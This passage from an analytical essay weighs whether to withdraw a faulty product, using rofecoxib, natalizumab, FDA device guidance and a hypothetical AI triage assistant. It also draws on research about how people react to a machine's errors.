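The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, had good substitutes and stayed on sale too long. Doctors prescribed it for arthritis because it caused fewer stomach problems than older anti-inflammatory drugs. In 2000, a large trial found that patients taking a high dose of rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, one of the older drugs.

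That trial had no placebo group, so the result could have meant that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Scientists argued about this for years. But the answer made little difference to a patient who could take naproxen instead, because under either explanation heart attacks were more likely on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Merck did not withdraw rofecoxib until September 2004.

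Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, its most common alternative, using the records of 1.4 million patients in California who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib (95% confidence interval 10% to 132%). For patients taking more than 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, the odds were about three and a half times those with celecoxib, although that estimate is based on only ten cases.

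Graham and colleagues also estimated that rofecoxib had led to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They based this on:

- about 107 million prescriptions from 1999 to September 2004, of which 17.6% were for high doses;
- a fivefold risk of heart attack at high doses and a doubled risk at standard doses, both from Merck's own trials;
- a normal rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, taken from the comparison groups in other studies.

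The estimate assumes that the risks in the trials applied to ordinary patients. The risks Graham and colleagues found in California were lower. Replacing the trial figures with their odds ratios against celecoxib gives about 48,000 to 77,000 extra cases. That is closer to the harm of keeping rofecoxib on sale, since many patients would have taken celecoxib instead. But celecoxib was not clearly safe either. In December 2004, researchers halted a trial of it after finding more heart attacks and strokes among patients on high doses.

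Under Graham and colleagues' original assumptions, high doses account for nearly half of the extra cases but made up less than a fifth of prescriptions. Banning high doses in 2000 could therefore have prevented much of the harm while the argument about standard doses continued.

In both cases, publicity was a poor guide to the size of the harm. In Japan, nobody could yet identify the women who would get cancer. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking rofecoxib had little reason to blame the drug.

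### Common errors in choosing the comparison

Critics of an AI system may compare it with an ideal doctor. If a careful doctor with plenty of time would miss only 1 emergency in 10,000, the assistant looks responsible for 80 extra missed emergencies a year. But at ten minutes each, 400,000 consultations would keep about 40 doctors busy full time. Unless the clinics can hire them, the comparison is irrelevant to whether to remove the assistant, although it may be a good argument for spending more on doctors. Developers can make the opposite mistake by comparing their system with an exhausted nurse.

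Comparisons based on the average user can hide people who would benefit from removing the system. Each year, the assistant tends to misread the breathing emergencies of 40 infants. Suppose this fault was there from the start, and the assistant missed 38 of these emergencies where nurses would have missed only 5. Removing the assistant would then prevent 33 missed emergencies among these infants but cause 113 among everyone else. That is still a net increase of 80, but the clinics could protect both groups by keeping the assistant and sending only these infants to a nurse. Averages can also mislead across countries, as they did with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine whose benefits were much greater where more children died of the disease.

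Another mistake is to compare the system with a service that has since closed. The alternative's 5 misses per 10,000 might come from a nurse telephone line that the clinics shut down when they bought the assistant. If hiring new nurses took three months, and an overstretched temporary line missed 10 in 10,000 until then, removing the assistant would lead to 70 extra missed emergencies in those months instead of 20. The new nurses might also be out of practice. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated advice could erode clinicians' skills. The clinics could avoid some of this harm by reopening the line before they switch the assistant off, if the assistant is safe enough to use in the meantime.

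It is better to measure the alternative while the system is still running. Penda ran its tool silently for clinicians in the comparison group and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The triage clinics could similarly send a small random share of patients to nurses while the assistant assesses the same patients in the background. The clinics could then follow up the cases where the nurses and the assistant disagree, and start to learn which emergencies each misses that the other catches.

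Even an unplanned outage can show what patients do without the assistant. One day without it affects about 1,100 consultations, far too few to compare rates of missed emergencies. But the clinics could phone those patients the following week to find out how many had reached a nurse, gone to hospital or given up.

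## Weighing benefit against risk

So far the clinics have compared only one kind of harm, because a missed emergency does the same damage whether the assistant or a nurse misses it. Regulators often have to compare different kinds. A drug might spare hundreds of patients a relapse and kill one, and to judge whether it does more good than harm, regulators have to decide how many relapses are as bad as a death. Some regulators list the factors officials should consider. Researchers have tried giving each outcome a numerical weight and adding up the results.

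### The FDA's list of factors

The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) is guidance for agency staff and manufacturers on devices that turn out to be faulty or riskier than expected. It is not binding and does not cover drugs. The FDA's website still listed it as final in August 2026.

The central question is "whether patients are better off if the device is or is not available". To answer it, staff first assess the kind, size and duration of the benefits, how many patients get them and how much patients value them. They also consider whether the device helps clinicians or carers, and whether another product could meet the same need.

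FDA staff then sort the possible harms into three levels: death or serious injury, minor or reversible injury, and malfunctions that hurt nobody. The likelihood of harm depends on how often the device fails, how often a failure injures someone and how many patients use it. For a diagnostic device, both missed diagnoses and false alarms count. Staff also consider how much risk patients will tolerate and whether the device endangers clinicians or carers.

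The guidance adds further factors, including these seven:

| Factor | What FDA staff consider | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How good the evidence is | The trial included few small children |
| Mitigation | What anyone can do to limit the harm | The clinics can send certain infants straight to a nurse |
| Detectability | Whether the maker or user can spot the fault | A parent can't tell that the advice is wrong |
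| Failure mode | How the device fails, and why | Every clinic runs the same software |
| Patient impact | What happens to patients if the device stays or goes | 120 missed emergencies a year or 200 |
| Preference for availability | Whether patients who understand the risk want to keep the device | The clinics could ask a sample of patients |
| The firm's record | Past faults, and how openly and quickly the firm dealt with them | The developer may or may not have sent complete logs |

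Under this method, FDA staff judge the risk that remains after any suitable precaution, so a vivid failure should not lead them to reject a device if a simple change would remove the danger. In its examples, the FDA also looks at the *additional risk* that a fault creates, because every device carries some risk even when it works as designed. If a faulty update caused 38 misses a year on top of the 120 that the clinics accepted at the start, only the 38 would count as additional risk.

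The FDA is more likely to let patients keep using a faulty device while the manufacturer works on a lasting repair if the device offers high benefit with little risk and patients have no suitable alternative. It is more likely to limit the device's availability if the benefit is low and the risk is high. *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (Ferriter, 2017), an FDA webinar on the guidance, presents this general rule as a two-column table, with one column for each case.

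A device with high benefit and high risk fits neither column, and many of the hardest cases are like this. The FDA offers no formula for them and lets staff weigh the factors differently from one decision to the next, so two officials could follow the guidance carefully and reach opposite conclusions. But both would have to consider what patients would use instead, which is easy to forget after a widely publicised death.

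### Three faulty devices

The FDA illustrates the guidance with hypothetical or simplified cases. Three of them end differently:

| | Coated implant | Home pregnancy test | Radiation therapy device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A malfunction that causes blood loss, more often than expected | Too many false positives in some lots | More damage to healthy tissue in some patients |
| Benefit | Reduces blood clots by more than 80% | Low, because the results are unreliable | 80% more effective against certain aggressive cancers than other technologies |
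| Alternatives | None comparable | Many | Several, all less effective |
| Result | Stays, with new instructions | The manufacturer removes the faulty lots | Stays, with a warning about a subgroup |

Surgeons had reported three malfunctions among about 3,000 implants, and none had caused a serious injury. Withdrawing the implant would have meant cancelling hundreds of operations. When a representative sample of patients learned about the problem, they generally still preferred the device. The malfunction rate was uncertain, because so few events are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, and surgeons may not have reported every case. But the decision did not depend on the exact rate, because even at 2.9 per 1,000, the benefit of preventing most clots would outweigh the harm of an occasional loss of blood.

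A false positive from the pregnancy test could delay a drug or procedure that a woman needed, and she was unlikely to notice the fault herself. The only remedy the manufacturer could suggest was removing the affected lots. Removal did almost no harm because women could buy another test.

The FDA put both recalls in Class II, the middle of its three hazard classes, but the implants stayed in use while the faulty tests were taken off sale. The outcomes differed mainly because patients had different alternatives to each product.

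The radiation device was inaccurate because of the technology itself, so the manufacturer could not fix it quickly. Withdrawing it would have deprived patients with aggressive cancers of their best treatment, including those who faced no extra risk. The FDA accepted a warning because doctors could identify the higher-risk patients and choose another treatment for them. A warning is less useful to a parent who consults the triage assistant at night and has nobody to explain what the warning means.

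In another example, a manufacturer recalled faulty biological indicators, which hospitals use to check that steam has sterilised their instruments. Within months, hospitals were delaying operations because they had too few indicators, and the manufacturer expected the shortage to last 18 months. The FDA then let the company sell the faulty indicators with revised instructions. FDA staff had no reports of infections and considered the risk low if hospitals followed those instructions. A decision to remove a product can therefore also need revising once its effects are clear.

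The FDA also gives an example in which the firm's record affects the result. A manufacturer of a cosmetic device had a backlog of uninvestigated complaints, some about injuries, and inspectors had criticised its complaint system before. The FDA could not tell how dangerous the device was, and patients had alternatives, so it sent a formal warning letter and investigated further. As with Cruise, poor reporting made every other figure from the company less reliable.

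### The European test for medicines

Under European law, authorities must suspend, revoke or change a medicine's authorisation if they conclude that the medicine is harmful, does not work or has risks that outweigh its benefits. When new safety data prompt a review by the European Medicines Agency, the agency's safety committee makes a recommendation and its committee on human medicines adopts an opinion. For medicines with EU-wide approval, the European Commission then makes the binding decision.

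This test weighs a medicine's benefits against its own risks. A drug could pass even if patients had a safer one that worked just as well, which was the problem with rofecoxib. A version of the triage assistant that missed 7 emergencies in 10,000 might also pass, because it is still much better than no triage at all, even though the old arrangement missed only 5. The FDA's device guidance accounts for this by including substitutes among its factors. In practice the EMA's experts also consider alternatives, as they did with natalizumab.

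### Natalizumab: the suspension

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, in which symptoms such as weakness suddenly appear or worsen, and many become disabled over time. The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 based on one-year results, in which it reduced relapses by 66% compared with a placebo. About 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more.

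On 28 February 2005, Biogen Idec suspended sales of Tysabri and stopped giving it in trials after two trial participants developed signs of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. The announcement, which the Center for Medicare Advocacy quotes, described one case as confirmed and fatal and the other as suspected. The FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)* says that nobody yet knew whether the drug was responsible.

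Two cases of PML were still strong evidence of a risk from natalizumab. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a presentation by a senior FDA official, reports that doctors had not previously associated PML with MS. Most people carry JC virus, which causes PML, but it normally harms only those with weak immune systems, and natalizumab works by keeping immune cells out of the brain. About 7,000 patients had received at least one dose. Both patients with PML had taken the drug for more than two years, but few others had, so thousands of others might have faced the same risk later.

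Biogen Idec rechecked its trial records and found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease (a bowel disorder) whose death doctors had attributed to a brain tumour. Yousry and colleagues then reviewed brain scans and tested the spinal fluid of 396 patients for the virus. *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* reports that they found no further cases, which implied a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months.

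The three cases among about 3,000 natalizumab trial patients match the count in the FDA's implant example, and the statistical range is the same, 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. But the implant patients had only lost some blood, while two of the three natalizumab patients had died and the third was severely disabled. Suspending the drug was reasonable while investigators looked for more cases, particularly because the risk might rise with longer use.

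It also did harm. Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*, later compared natalizumab with two older drugs, interferon beta-1a and glatiramer acetate. Their figures imply the following for every 1,000 patients over two years:

| Patients with | Natalizumab | Interferon | Glatiramer | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 280 | 450 | 490 | 540 |
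| Worsening disability | 110 | 140 | 180 | 230 |
| PML | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 1,000 patients switched from natalizumab to interferon, about 170 more would relapse and 30 more would have worsening disability, while one or two would avoid PML. These estimates are rough because they combine separate trials with different patients.

Disease activity returned when patients stopped taking natalizumab. *Natalizumab in Multiple Sclerosis*, a review of long-term treatment, describes a study of 1,866 trial participants whose dosing had stopped. Among the 544 who took no other drug, disease activity peaked after four to seven months. Some of the damage from stopping can last. *Multiple Sclerosis Disease Activity and Disability Following Discontinuation of Natalizumab for Pregnancy* (Hellwig, Tokic and colleagues, 2022) covers 274 pregnancies and reports that more than 10% of the women still had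 significant disability from relapses a year after giving birth. Those women stopped because of pregnancy, so the figure may not apply to patients who lost the drug in 2005.

### Natalizumab: the return

The FDA let trials resume in February 2006 and held a public meeting of its advisory committee in March. Patients who knew the drug could kill them asked for it back. BioWorld quotes one who said "we also understand the risks of doing nothing", and another, Heather Smith, who wanted patients to "create their own risk-benefit analysis". A doctor for one of the patients who died disagreed. He said his patient's MS diagnosis "was never clearly established", called her enrolment in the trial "incomprehensible" and questioned whether the companies could run further studies properly.

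His objection shows a limit of the other patients' testimony. People with severe MS can accept a risk of PML in return for fewer relapses, but a patient who doesn't have MS takes that risk with no benefit. Asking patients what they want doesn't protect someone who has been misdiagnosed, so bringing the drug back also required checks on who received it.

The committee voted unanimously to return natalizumab to the market. It voted 7–5 to allow the drug as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was more cautious when it approved the return on 5 June 2006. It recommended the drug mainly for patients whom other drugs had failed or who could not tolerate them, and told doctors not to combine it with other MS drugs. The agency acknowledged that there would be more deaths (FDAnews, 2006). European authorities approved the drug the same month,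 but only for patients with highly active disease.

In the United States, patients could get natalizumab only through a programme called TOUCH. As Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, explain, its rules worked as follows:

- every patient and prescriber had to enrol, and only authorised centres could give the infusion;
- staff completed a checklist before each infusion, and any warning sign meant they had to get the prescriber's permission to continue;
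- if a centre did not return a patient's checklist, the manufacturer generally stopped sending the drug for that patient;
- the prescriber had to authorise treatment again every six months.

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* adds that doctors had to scan each patient's brain before treatment so they could later tell PML from a relapse. They had to examine each patient after three and six months, then every six months.

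TOUCH also collected better data than ordinary side-effect reports, because the FDA could see how many people took natalizumab as well as how many fell ill. By August 2008, two European patients who took no other MS drug had developed PML, according to the FDA's *Historical Information on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006). Avoiding other MS drugs was therefore not enough to prevent PML.

The early estimate was too low for long-term treatment. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* counts 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, when the overall risk was 3.96 per 1,000 patients, above the top of the range estimated from the original three cases. The arithmetic was right, but it was based on patients who had taken the drug for about 18 months, and the risk rises sharply after two years.

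European regulators reviewed the drug after 23 new cases of PML appeared between July 2008 and October 2009. Nixon and colleagues report that the EMA's experts concluded the benefits still outweighed the risks for patients with highly active disease, partly because those patients had few other options. The regulators strengthened the warnings so that doctors would detect PML earlier.

### A blood test to sort patients

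Researchers found three signs of higher risk: longer treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to JC virus in the blood. Temple gives these rates for patients with antibodies, up to September 2013:

| Time on natalizumab | PML per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressants | PML per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 months | 3 | 13 |
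| 49–72 months | 7 | 9 |

*Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) puts the risk of PML at about 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies. For those with high antibody levels, the risk is 1 in 113 after two to four years of treatment, almost 90 times as high. In one study the paper describes, 44% of patients had no antibodies before treatment, so they could take natalizumab with very little danger of PML. About one in nine of those patients developed antibodies during treatment, so doctors repeat the test about every six months.

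An average of about 4 cases per 1,000 therefore described hardly anyone.

If American and European regulators had kept natalizumab off the market from 2006, most of the 566 infections worldwide by 2015 would not have happened. But at a rate of 3.96 infections per 1,000 patients, 566 cases imply that about 143,000 people took the drug. If they had all taken interferon for two years instead, about 24,000 more would have relapsed and 4,300 more would have had their disability worsen. These figures probably understate natalizumab's benefit, since many of the patients had already tried interferon without success. Doctors would also have had much less data for identifying the patients at low risk.

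It is less clear how much the restrictions themselves reduced PML. Jones and Katz, who worked on the programme at the FDA, ended their presentation by asking "Does it really help?" TOUCH made sure that patients and doctors knew about the danger and looked for symptoms, but no drug could cure the infection. Early detection probably saved lives, because doctors could stop the infusions and let the immune system recover. Glenn and colleagues report survival rates of 70% or more, although many survivors are disabled.

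They also report that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, works about as well as natalizumab with a far lower risk of PML. A risk that was reasonable for many patients in 2006 may now be unreasonable for similar patients. A decision to keep a product should include a date for comparing it with newer alternatives.

### Putting weights on different harms

Whether 566 cases of PML are a fair price for 24,000 fewer patients with relapses depends on how bad each outcome is. Nixon and colleagues tried to measure this for PROTECT, a European research project that the EMA coordinated. They asked patient representatives how much it mattered to avoid each outcome and turned the answers into weights. One of their methods calculates a *weighted net clinical benefit*:

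net benefit = sum over all outcomes of (weight × difference in the share of patients affected)

The table applies it to natalizumab and interferon, using the weights and differences in PROTECT's *Weighted Net Clinical Benefit (w-NCB)*. A plus sign means patients do better on natalizumab.

| Outcome | Weight | Difference per 1,000 patients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | 3.9 | +170 | +0.66 |
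| Flu-like reactions | 1.1 | +210 | +0.23 |
| Infusion or injection reactions | 2.8 | +76 | +0.21 |
| Worsening disability | 5.6 | +30 | +0.17 |
| Seizures | 5.6 | +10 | +0.06 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 11.2 | −10 | −0.11 |
| PML | 55.9 | −1.5 | −0.08 |
| Serious herpes infections | 6.7 | −10 | −0.07 |
| Allergic reactions | 1.1 | −50 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | +1.01 |

Natalizumab scores higher, as it also does against glatiramer (+1.01) and placebo (+1.21). PML, the brain infection that led to the suspension, has by far the largest weight, but it is so rare that it contributes less to the total than raised liver enzymes. The reduction in flu-like symptoms contributes almost three times as much as PML.

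Nixon and colleagues were uneasy about this. They note that officials who balance everything in their heads give rare disasters more importance than the calculation does, and they ask which approach is better. People tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, which favours the calculation. But the calculation's weights may be wrong. They treat one case of PML as equal to 10 patients with worsening disability, or about 14 with a relapse, which seems low for an infection that kills many of the patients who get it. The patient representatives may have underrated PML because they had lived with MS but not with PML. Comparing very large and very small numbers is also difficult. PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* adds that regulators and patients started with very different views of the drug, so the answer depends on whose weights the analysts use.

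Anyone who doubts a weight can do a *break-even* analysis, which calculates how far the weight would have to change to change the decision. With the weights in the table, natalizumab remains better than interferon until PML affects about 20 patients in 1,000. If minor reactions to the drugs don't count, the limit falls to about 12 in 1,000. Among patients who have antibodies and have taken immunosuppressants, the rate is 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years of treatment, which is above the lower limit, so they should probably choose another drug. The rate among patients without antibodies is far below that limit.

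Nixon and colleagues also calculated the weight that would have justified the 2005 withdrawal. At that weight, one case of PML counts as much as about 60 patients with worsening disability, which is six times the original weight. Natalizumab still beat a placebo, even when they doubled the rate of PML. But the break-even point against interferon would fall to about 3.3 cases per 1,000, which is below the overall rate in 2015. Anyone who weighs PML this heavily should oppose giving natalizumab to everyone but could still support it for patients with a negative blood test.

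The 2005 decision may not show how much weight anyone gave to PML, though. Biogen Idec suspended the drug before it knew the rate of PML, and it might have done the same even if it had given PML much less weight. A decision to stop made before the rate of a harm is known is poor evidence about how to weigh that harm afterward.

### The options for the triage assistant

If the clinics count every missed emergency equally, they can use the same approach without choosing weights. Suppose the investigation finds that the assistant performs badly in one language, instead of finding a fault involving infants' breathing. The assistant handles 400,000 consultations a year, including 20,000 in that language, where it misses 30 emergencies per 10,000 consultations. That accounts for 60 of the 120 yearly misses. The other 60 occur in 380,000 consultations, or about 1.6 per 10,000. The alternative misses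 5 per 10,000 in every language.

| Option | Misses in the affected language | Misses in other languages | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the assistant for everyone | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Withdraw it completely | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Exclude the affected language | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Excluding the affected language is better than keeping the assistant for everyone, which is better than withdrawing it entirely. Even speakers of that language are better off under exclusion, with 10 misses among them instead of the 60 if they keep the assistant. This matters because adding up harms to different people is morally contentious.

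The result could change if the inputs are wrong:

| If instead | Keep | Withdraw | Exclude | Fewest misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses 10 per 10,000 in the affected language | 80 | 200 | 70 | Exclude |
| Speakers of that language would get no consultation, and 20 per 10,000 would have a missed emergency | 120 | 230 | 100 | Exclude |
| Nurses without interpreters miss 40 per 10,000 in that language | 120 | 270 | 140 | Keep |
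| The assistant misses 6 per 10,000 in the other languages | 288 | 200 | 238 | Withdraw |
| The alternative misses only 1 per 10,000 in every language | 120 | 40 | 62 | Withdraw |

Excluding the language is better than keeping the assistant for everyone only if the alternative misses fewer than 30 per 10,000 in that language. Complete withdrawal is better than exclusion only if the alternative misses fewer than about 1.6 per 10,000 in the other languages, or if the assistant itself misses more than 5 per 10,000 in them. The clinics only need to know whether each rate is above or below its threshold, not its exact value.

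A warning to nurses would be a weaker remedy than exclusion. Nurses would have to catch five out of six of the assistant's misses in that language to bring the total down to 70. The FDA's radiation example worked because doctors could tell which patients were at risk and offer them another treatment. Here, nurses would have to reliably tell which patients the assistant had misjudged, and if they could do that, they would have little need for the assistant.

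Exclusion may also work less well than the table suggests. If staff identify only 80% of the speakers, the total is 80 misses instead of 70. Some patients may also switch to a language they speak poorly to keep using the assistant. If the assistant missed 50 emergencies per 10,000 among them, exclusion would do more harm than good once about 56% of the speakers had switched. The clinics should therefore check what excluded patients do.

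Finally, the estimate of 30 misses per 10,000 consultations may come from little data. If the investigators found 6 misses in 2,000 consultations, the 95% range is about 11 to 65 per 10,000, entirely above the alternative's 5. If they found 1 miss in 333, the range is 0.8 to 167, so the assistant could be better than the alternative in that language too.

Even then, the clinics should probably exclude the language while they collect more data. If the assistant really misses 30 per 10,000 in that language, exclusion prevents 50 missed emergencies a year. If it does as well in that language as in others, exclusion leads to about 7 more missed emergencies a year. If those are the only two possibilities, exclusion is better as long as the chance of a real fault is above about 12%.

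## Whether a machine's harm should be judged more strictly

The clinics' calculations count every missed emergency equally. Many people feel that a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a person, and some would accept more deaths overall to avoid deaths caused by machines. They may have a good reason or may be misjudging the risk. Experiments can show how strong this reaction is and what triggers it, but not whether it is justified.

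### How people react to a machine's mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model along with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

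The model was the better choice, worth $1.78 on average compared with $1.38. But people who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors had no clear effect on whether they chose their own forecasts. The pattern was the same when participants chose between the model and another person. It also appeared, more weakly, in a task about airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

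Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment chance could explain the difference. Avoiding the model was a mistake in this setting, because it lost them money and nobody's life or rights were at stake.

Later work shows that people don't dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They note that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how much people use algorithms, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey themselves found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were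 more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

The clinics could likewise let nurses overrule the assistant. That might restore confidence without improving care, because the health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at recognising helpful advice. The public also has less evidence than the participants did, since after a vivid failure people have seen one error by the assistant and none of its successes.

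Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff tested a more extreme reaction in 2003. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes their experiment, in which participants chose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% risk of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the air bag itself would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. According to Newsday, most people chose the first car. When the researchers attributed the small extra risk to something other than the air bag, most chose the second.

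In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second, including one killed by the air bag. Choosing the first car therefore makes sense only if one death from an air bag is as bad as about 100 other deaths. Koehler and Gershoff call this reaction *betrayal aversion*, because the product causes the harm it was supposed to prevent. In *Safety First?*, they report that the aversion was weaker when people chose for someone else or saw the risks shown in a picture. A clinic manager might therefore feel it less than a patient does.

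Blame follows a similar pattern. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, responded to a case in which a patient came to harm in hospital. They rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.8 on average if an AI system had acted alone, 5.1 if a doctor had worked with it, and 4.7 if a doctor had acted alone. A second study, with 602 people, distinguished three ways of working together:

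| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviews its answer | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| A doctor makes an independent assessment using AI | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Doctor alone | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Having a doctor review the AI's answer barely reduces the blame on the hospital, so clinics that plan to protect themselves by having a nurse approve each decision will probably get little protection. This doesn't show that people are irrational. Choi and colleagues asked about the hospital's blame, and a doctor who makes a mistake can take some of it. When AI acts alone, the hospital that chose it is an obvious party to hold responsible.

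Many people also expect machines to be nearly perfect. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said they would more readily accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because "to err is human". Peng Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that people in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

Even an unjustified reaction can change how well the assistant works. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues (2026) in which people described symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to AI instead of a doctor. If publicity about the child's death makes parents less thorough, the assistant could miss more emergencies. The clinics should then count those misses in its miss rate, but not give each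 one extra weight.

### Deaths that the alternative would have prevented

Scholars disagree about whether betrayal aversion is an error. In *Moral heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) argues that people rely on moral rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes lead to absurd judgements. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply that it may be sensible to avoid a safety product that might betray its user. In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Rowe points out that primary care has a diagnostic error rate of 10–15%, so anyone who rejects AI because it might make mistakes should reject the existing system too. That is a good answer to a demand for perfection, but someone could accept that both systems make mistakes and still have a particular reason to give the machine's mistakes more weight.

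One such reason is that the assistant may kill patients whom the alternative would have saved. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a mathematical definition of this kind of harm. They compare what happened to each person with what would have happened under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

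benefit = average of max(0, actual outcome − outcome under the default)

The "max" means that one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in average outcomes, so the definition splits that difference into two parts.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is also 0.8.

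| Per 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 100 |

Treatment 1 never makes a patient worse off. Of every 1,000 patients, 500 would have recovered without treatment, and Treatment 2 kills a fifth of those 500, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The two treatments have the same survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the first.

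*Harm aversion*, written λ, is the extra weight a decision-maker gives to harm over an equal benefit. The decision-maker maximises benefit − (1 + λ) × harm. If λ is 0, only average outcomes matter. If λ is 1, each harm counts as much as two benefits of the same size.

For the triage assistant, the natural default at the time of approval was the old arrangement. The harm is then *b* and the benefit is *c*, and the clinics know only that *c* − *b* is 80:

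| Only the assistant misses (*b*) | Only the old arrangement misses (*c*) | Withdrawal is better if each harm counts as more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | No weight is high enough |
| 20 | 100 | 5 benefits |
| 40 | 120 | 3 benefits |
| 120 | 200 | 1.7 benefits |

Moderate harm aversion could therefore justify withdrawing the assistant if it and the nurses miss entirely different patients, but not if the nurses would also have missed most of the patients it misses. The clinics could estimate *b* by running the assistant alongside nurses.

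The result also depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard medical practice. But once patients have used the assistant for years, keeping it might be the standard practice. If so, withdrawing it is the action that causes harm, and greater harm aversion strengthens the case against withdrawal.

Someone could reply that clinics that withdraw the assistant are only ceasing to help, and that people generally have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to help. This reply is weaker if the clinics closed their nurse telephone line when they bought the assistant, because they made patients depend on it. The distinction between causing harm and failing to help also counts in the assistant's favour, because a child whose emergency it misses dies of an illness, whereas an air bag or a car can kill a healthy person.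 The assistant comes closest to causing the death when it reassures parents who would otherwise have gone straight to hospital.

Harm aversion can also be a reason to adjust a system instead of removing it. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Choosing a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. The clinics might similarly lower the level of risk at which the assistant sends a patient to hospital. It would miss fewer emergencies but refer more patients unnecessarily.

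The definition can also help the clinics decide what they owe the family. They could mix the child's consultation with others and give them all to ten nurses who don't know the outcomes. If nine would have sent the child to hospital, the old arrangement would have had roughly a 90% chance of catching the emergency. The parents would then have a strong claim to compensation, even though keeping the assistant might still be right.

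### Consent, and judging a risk before or after

Patients may not have consented to the assistant, and small children can't consent. But nobody asked patients to accept the nurses' rate of 5 misses per 10,000 either. The clinics can address the objection by telling patients both miss rates and letting them ask for a nurse. If a tenth of patients did so and the nurses could handle them, there would be 8 more missed emergencies a year, among people who had chosen that risk.

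Consent is harder to get from people who don't use the system. A pedestrian can't opt out of encountering robotaxis, even without riding in one. If the robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace, the pedestrian still benefits. But if they only save passengers money, the pedestrian takes on a risk for someone else's gain.

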